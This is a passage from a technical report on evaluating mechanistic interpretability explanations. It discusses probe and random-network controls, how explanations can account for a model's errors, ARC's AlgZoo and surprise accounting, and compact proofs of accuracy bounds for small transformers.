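A similar problem arises with probes, such as those Bai and colleagues used to look for the running sum. A flexible probe may learn to compute a quantity itself instead of detecting it in the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which the same kind of probe learns to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word. Nothing in the network's training encourages it to represent these labels, so high accuracy shows that the probe can memorise them. Hewitt and Liang therefore judge a probe by its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts later applied the idea to causal abstraction.

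Probing an untrained network with the real labels tests how much of the information was available before training. Control tasks don't test this, because they change the labels but keep the trained network. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability tools, reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained Pythia model with a billion parameters and 84% on a randomly initialised one. Random layers can preserve a lot of information about the input, so 84% accuracy on a trained model would not show that it had learned to represent the concept.

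The benchmark mainly evaluates sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. A language model can then describe the text that activates each feature. Researchers score each description by testing whether a language model can use it to recognise where the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model at its original random weights, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was clearer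 in the smallest models.

The scores still measure something, because the descriptions scored close to chance in a further control, where Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual embedding. In the random networks, a given word still had a consistent embedding. Features there tended to respond to one word or a few, so a description such as "active on the word *mango*" can be accurate. Features responded to a wider range of words in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. The descriptions may therefore be accurate for both kinds of model, but a high score doesn't show that a feature results from learning.

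Other scores separate trained and random models better. *SAEBench* found that most of its supervised scores, which test features against labelled concepts, were clearly better for the trained model, while description scores were only slightly better. But one supervised score was higher for the random model, even though it seems specific to learned concepts. It measures whether removing the features for one concept affects the probe for that concept without affecting the probes for other concepts.

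### What should count against a finding

If the claim is that a model learned an algorithm, a high score on an untrained model is a false positive. A high score on a trained model that fails the task may be correct, because a partly trained network can contain a working circuit while memorized answers still dominate its output, as Nanda and colleagues found. A failing model is therefore a useful extra comparison but cannot replace an untrained one.

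Methods that fit an adjustable component to the network, such as an alignment map, probe or sparse autoencoder, have the most need for an untrained network as a control. The control should use the same architecture, the same amount of data and an equally thorough search, repeated with several sets of random weights. Ablation doesn't fit such a component, and an untrained network has little performance to lose. A more useful comparison for ablation is to remove a random set of the network's own components of the same size, as Quirke and colleagues did for their addition circuit.

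| Method | Main controls | What counts against the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment map | Untrained network; rival algorithm; new names or objects in the test | Similar IIA for the untrained network or the rival |
| Probe | Untrained network; arbitrary labels | Similar accuracy in either control |
| Feature descriptions | Network with random weights | Similar scores, or features that mostly track single words |
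| Ablation | Random set of components of the same size | The random set preserves the behaviour equally well |

Failing these controls removes the support for a finding but does not refute it. If a non-linear map scores 100% on both a trained and an untrained network, the trained one may still use the algorithm, but showing this requires a more restricted map or a harder test. Passing the controls doesn't prove the finding either. A trained network may score higher than an untrained one because it represents the inputs more usefully, even if it uses a different algorithm, so the comparison with a rival algorithm also matters.

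## How can an explanation account for the model's errors?

An explanation can pass those controls and still fail to explain any of the model's errors. When errors are rare, missing all of them barely lowers the explanation's overall agreement with the model.

### Agreement with the model and with the rule

Suppose a task has two possible answers, a model gets 97% of inputs right, and an explanation gives the same answer as the model on 94%. Whenever the model and the explanation disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the explanation's accuracy depends on how many of the disagreements fall on the model's errors. If none do, the explanation is right on 97 − 6 = 91% of inputs. If the explanation corrects all of the model's errors, half of the disagreements are corrections and half are new mistakes, so it is right on 97 − 3 + 3 = 97%.

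The table shows these two extremes for 10,000 inputs, along with the target rule.

| Account | Same answer as the model | Right answers | Model's errors reproduced | Errors the model doesn't make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 9,400 | 9,100 | 300 of 300 | 600 |
| Explanation B | 9,400 | 9,700 | 0 of 300 | 300 |
| Target rule | 9,700 | 10,000 | 0 of 300 | 0 |

Overall agreement can't distinguish A from B, and the target rule scores higher than both, even though anyone can write down that rule without looking inside the model. This happened with Casper's transformer, where his secret rule matched the model's labels more often than the two filters did.

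Agreement on the model's errors does distinguish the explanations. Explanation A predicts 900 errors, including all 300 that the model makes. If it had placed 900 errors at random, it would have matched only about 27 of the model's, so A contains information about how the model fails. But this score isn't enough by itself either, because an explanation that always gives the opposite of the right answer would also reproduce all 300 errors. A researcher should therefore report both the share of the model's errors that the explanation predicts and the share of predicted errors that the model makes. For A, these are 100% and 33%.

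Tasks with many possible answers allow a stricter test, because the explanation can also predict which wrong answer the model gives. When the task is addition modulo 113, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a 1 in 112 chance of matching the model's.

A random sample of an accurate model's outputs contains few errors. A thousand random inputs would produce about 30 errors here, and an explanation that reproduced 20 of them could account for anywhere from about 50% to 80% of the model's errors overall. It is better to collect errors deliberately, as Quirke and Barez did by testing sums with long carries.

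### Analysing only the correct answers

Many studies avoid the question by discarding the inputs that the model gets wrong, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they searched for arithmetic circuits. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first step of a method for finding where an explanation holds, to separate failures of the explanation from the model's failures at the task.

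Filtering out inputs that the network gets wrong before any swap makes interchange interventions easier to interpret. On those inputs, a swap can fail to produce the algorithm's answer even when the swapped state stores exactly what the researcher thinks it does.

The more inputs the filter removes, the more evidence is lost. Li and colleagues lost almost none because their network for a logic task was 99.7% accurate, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' subtraction circuit for Pythia-6.9B is based on the 4% of prompts that the model got right. In both cases, the model and the rule give identical answers on every remaining input, so only the ordinary outputs on the discarded inputs could show that an explanation describes the model better than the rule does.

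Filtering can also let in correct answers that the mechanism didn't produce. If a model can work out 80% of the inputs to a yes-or-no task and guesses on the rest, it scores about 90%, and about one in nine of the answers that pass the filter is a lucky guess. Filtering also doesn't remove every failure at the task. For example, a researcher studying a network that adds three numbers might transfer the sum of the first two from 4 + 5 + 6 into 1 + 2 + 3. The algorithm then requires the network to compute 9 + 3 = 12, which it may be unable to do even if it answers both original questions correctly.

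A researcher can keep most of the benefit of filtering by using the inputs the model answers correctly to find the mechanism, then testing the finished explanation on the discarded inputs. The researcher should also report the share of inputs that passed the filter alongside the result.

### Different explanations for different inputs

A network may handle different inputs in different ways. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allow for this by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They used linear alignment maps and IIA to test what each layer stores. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only their sum. Between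 those layers, every informative description was only partly accurate. Of the descriptions that involved a partial sum, the best was that the network had added X and Y but not yet Z.

Pîslar and colleagues suspected that the layers in between were at different stages for different inputs. Their combined models divide the inputs into groups and assign each group its own algorithm. Inputs that fit none of the proposed algorithms go to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network outputs X + Y + Z. The trivial model is always faithful here but explains nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues report both faithfulness, measured by IIA, and strength, the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm.

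The assignment works as follows.

1. For each candidate algorithm, swap the relevant internal state between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and record how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how many successful swaps they take part in, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the largest group that any candidate achieves, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.

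In Pîslar and colleagues' second task, the network evaluated 64 logical expressions, such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). In one candidate algorithm, layer 10 still stores the operator in front of X, while in another it already stores X with both operators applied. Each algorithm covered less than half of the expressions with perfect faithfulness, but combining them raised this to 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the faithfulness threshold to 80%, single algorithms already covered every expression, so combining them helps only when high faithfulness is required.

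Both networks solved their tasks perfectly. It seems natural to extend the method to a partly trained model, with one algorithm for the inputs it gets right and another for its errors, but that is an inference, and the candidates would have to include faulty procedures, such as addition that ignores long carries. The current candidates all compute the right answer, so none of them could reproduce an error. The trivial model is faithful only because the network always outputs the correct sum, so it would fail too.

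A single faulty procedure may also explain a model's behavior better than a combination of procedures. Quirke and Barez's network uses one limited procedure for both its right and its wrong answers, which an analyst might never notice after first separating the inputs the network gets right from those it gets wrong.

Choosing the groups to maximise agreement also inflates the scores, because some inputs will fit an algorithm by chance. Li and colleagues, who build on this work, address the problem by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In their logic task, the answer is "true" if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 holds. They deliberately tested a bad hypothesis, that a certain position in layer 7 already stores the final answer, and got an IIA of 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether conditions 1 and 2 both held. When they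 don't both hold, the final answer depends only on condition 3, so a position that stores only condition 3 appears to store the answer.

This diagnosis also explains the mediocre score. If each condition holds half the time and the position stores only condition 3, the bad hypothesis should succeed on about 81% of swaps, close to the 78% IIA that Li and colleagues measured. Without the diagnosis, that score could have meant that the explanation was mostly correct, with some noise.

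They also studied a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs. The rate was 81% among questions about the first three statements or the last one, and 97% in a group that a classifier identified from the model's internal features. Yet the model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, so it must have some other way of finding statements in the middle of the list. The inputs that an explanation fails to cover are therefore not necessarily the ones that the model gets wrong.

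Li and colleagues discard wrong answers before forming the groups, so their results don't show which group the errors would fall into. A simple next step would be to put the errors back and check whether they are concentrated in the poorly explained group.

### Deriving an error rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a more demanding standard, under which an explanation of a network should let an analyst estimate its loss or accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. An analyst who knows only that a network chooses between ten answers might estimate 10% accuracy, and a good explanation should give a much closer estimate. It must also explain the network's errors, because an account of only how the network gets answers right would lead to an estimate of 100%.

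ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of very small networks for testing such explanations. The three that ARC discusses in detail are recurrent networks rather than transformers. Their input is a sequence of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They read the numbers one at a time, updating a few neurons at each step, and must then give the position of the second-largest. ARC also used what it learned to build better networks by hand.

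| Parameters | Sequence length | Accuracy | Hand-built version | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.992% | 100% | Error rate derived from the weights |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Nearly complete, in ARC's view |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | Incomplete |

The smallest network takes two numbers, so finding the second-largest means finding the smaller one. Its answer depends on the difference between its two logits. ARC showed from the weights that this difference always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, but their values differ across six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane.

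A perfect network would switch its answer exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. In four of the regions, the larger coefficient always gives the right answer. The other two regions contain the line, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. The coefficients there are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer along a line tilted from x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Errors fall in the two thin slivers between the lines, which together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full circle of 2π. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. ARC reports that the measured rate is very close to this.

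The derivation also shows that the network can fail only when the two numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about 0.05%. Estimating such a small error rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of random inputs, while the derivation took only a few calculations.

The network with 32 parameters is a better test for this report's question because it gets about one sequence in 67 wrong. Checking every region separately would take too many steps, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together. The resulting accuracy estimates were roughly as precise as those from random testing with the same amount of computation. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than in the first case. An explanation can therefore cover an imperfect network's errors, at least when the network is this small.

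The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, and ARC has worked out what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others each approximate the largest number when a different position is left out. These maxima are useful for the task because the lowest of them is the second-largest number. For the sequence 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 5 and 9, and the lowest is 5. ARC's hand-built network computes all ten of these maxima with 22 neurons and reaches 99% accuracy.

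The trained network makes errors on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built one on only 1%, so the hand-built network must get right at least 79% of the sequences that the trained one gets wrong. The hand-built network is therefore a good account of how to solve the task, but it explains little about why the trained network fails. ARC doesn't claim otherwise. It says that it can't yet interpret the dense connections of most of the other 11 neurons and hasn't dealt with the errors in its own approximations. Random testing is also hard to beat for estimating accuracy, since a test on 10,000 sequences would typically be within 0.2 percentage points.

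A correct estimate of accuracy is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of individual errors. Explanation B in the first table would estimate the model's accuracy at exactly 97% without reproducing any of its errors. ARC makes coincidental matches unlikely by asking that a method work on average over many networks, either trained from different starting weights or made by adding noise to one network's weights. A method could still estimate the error rates correctly while failing to predict which inputs cause the errors.

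### Surprise accounting

An explanation could also account for errors by listing them, which would be accurate but not illuminating. ARC's surprise accounting can penalise this by adding two quantities, both measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first is the total surprise of the facts about the weights that the explanation relies on. The second is how surprising the network's accuracy remains once the explanation is known.

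ARC's total for the network with 10 parameters is about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions away from the line
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, since a match to within 1 part in 2,048 is as surprising as 11 coin tosses
- close to 0 bits for the accuracy itself, which the calculation gives almost exactly

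ARC compares this total with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, and counts the network as fully understood if the explanation's total is no larger. The two numbers plausibly match for this network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The comparison is approximate because nobody has measured how many bits training used.

The method rules out brute force for larger networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one would soon require more bits than writing down all the weights.

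ARC applies this accounting to accuracy rather than to lists of errors, but a similar count distinguishes explaining errors from recording them. Suppose a network gets 383 of the 12,769 pairs in modular addition wrong, which is 3%. Specifying which 383 takes about 2,500 bits if they follow no pattern. If the difference between a and b took only a few values across these errors, as might happen when copies of the pizza algorithm are missing, a short description would identify most of them. Errors that come from stored training answers may have no such description, and an analyst could then be unable to improve on a long list.

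### Proving a lower bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. They trained 151 one-layer, attention-only transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A proof can use this mechanism to avoid checking every input, as long as it assumes the worst about whatever the mechanism leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

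| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention and copying mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. To certify 10, 40, 25, 30, for example, it checks sequences made from 40, 30 and one of the other two numbers. If the network gets all of these right, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it gets the original sequence right too. The proof needs about four million times less calculation than running every input.

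The shorter proof in the bottom row relies more on the explanation but proves a weaker bound, because its simplifications leave out small parts of the real computation. Among proofs that treated attention as depending on a single quantity, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks where this was closer to true. Gross and colleagues conclude that the tightness of a bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using this method to grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity, however they were obtained.

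The method doesn't require a network that has mastered its task, because the theorems hold for any weights and a less accurate network would get a smaller bound. But an explanation can raise a lower bound on accuracy only by accounting for right answers, so discovering exactly why a network fails on certain sequences couldn't raise it at all. The middle proof fails to certify about 4.7% of inputs, while the networks get only about 0.08% wrong, so fewer than 2% of the uncertified inputs are real errors. Gross and colleagues' framework allows scores other than accuracy, so one could instead try to prove directly how often the network gives the answer that the explanation predicts, right or wrong.

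Their analysis suggests where some of the errors might be. The copying mechanism is unreliable for numbers below about 7, which matters when all four numbers are that small. Roughly 0.01% of sequences are like this, so they could explain less than a fifth of the average error rate. Near-ties might also cause errors. For the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the attention ratio implies that 40 gets only about 53% of the attention, with the rest going to 39. The longest proof runs the network on every input, so it would be easy to check whether the actual errors follow this pattern.

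Partly trained networks would probably be harder to certify than their accuracy suggests. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained terms were the main obstacle to their proofs. A proof has to assume that these terms combine in the most damaging way, so the bound on accuracy can fall almost to zero even when their actual effect is slight. In a partly trained network, memorized answers that interfere with a circuit for the rule would be unexplained terms of this kind.

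ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* responds to this work by proposing estimates instead of guarantees. An estimate can assume that unexplained terms behave typically, so it doesn't collapse in the same way, but it can turn out to be wrong. ARC is now developing such estimates for networks with random weights, which it thinks could lead to methods for trained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that these estimates are more efficient than random sampling when the layers are wide enough. The networks' outputs can be estimated even though the networks have learned nothing. ARC says the methods still break down as networks get deeper, and that good estimates for trained networks are difficult even when the networks are tiny.
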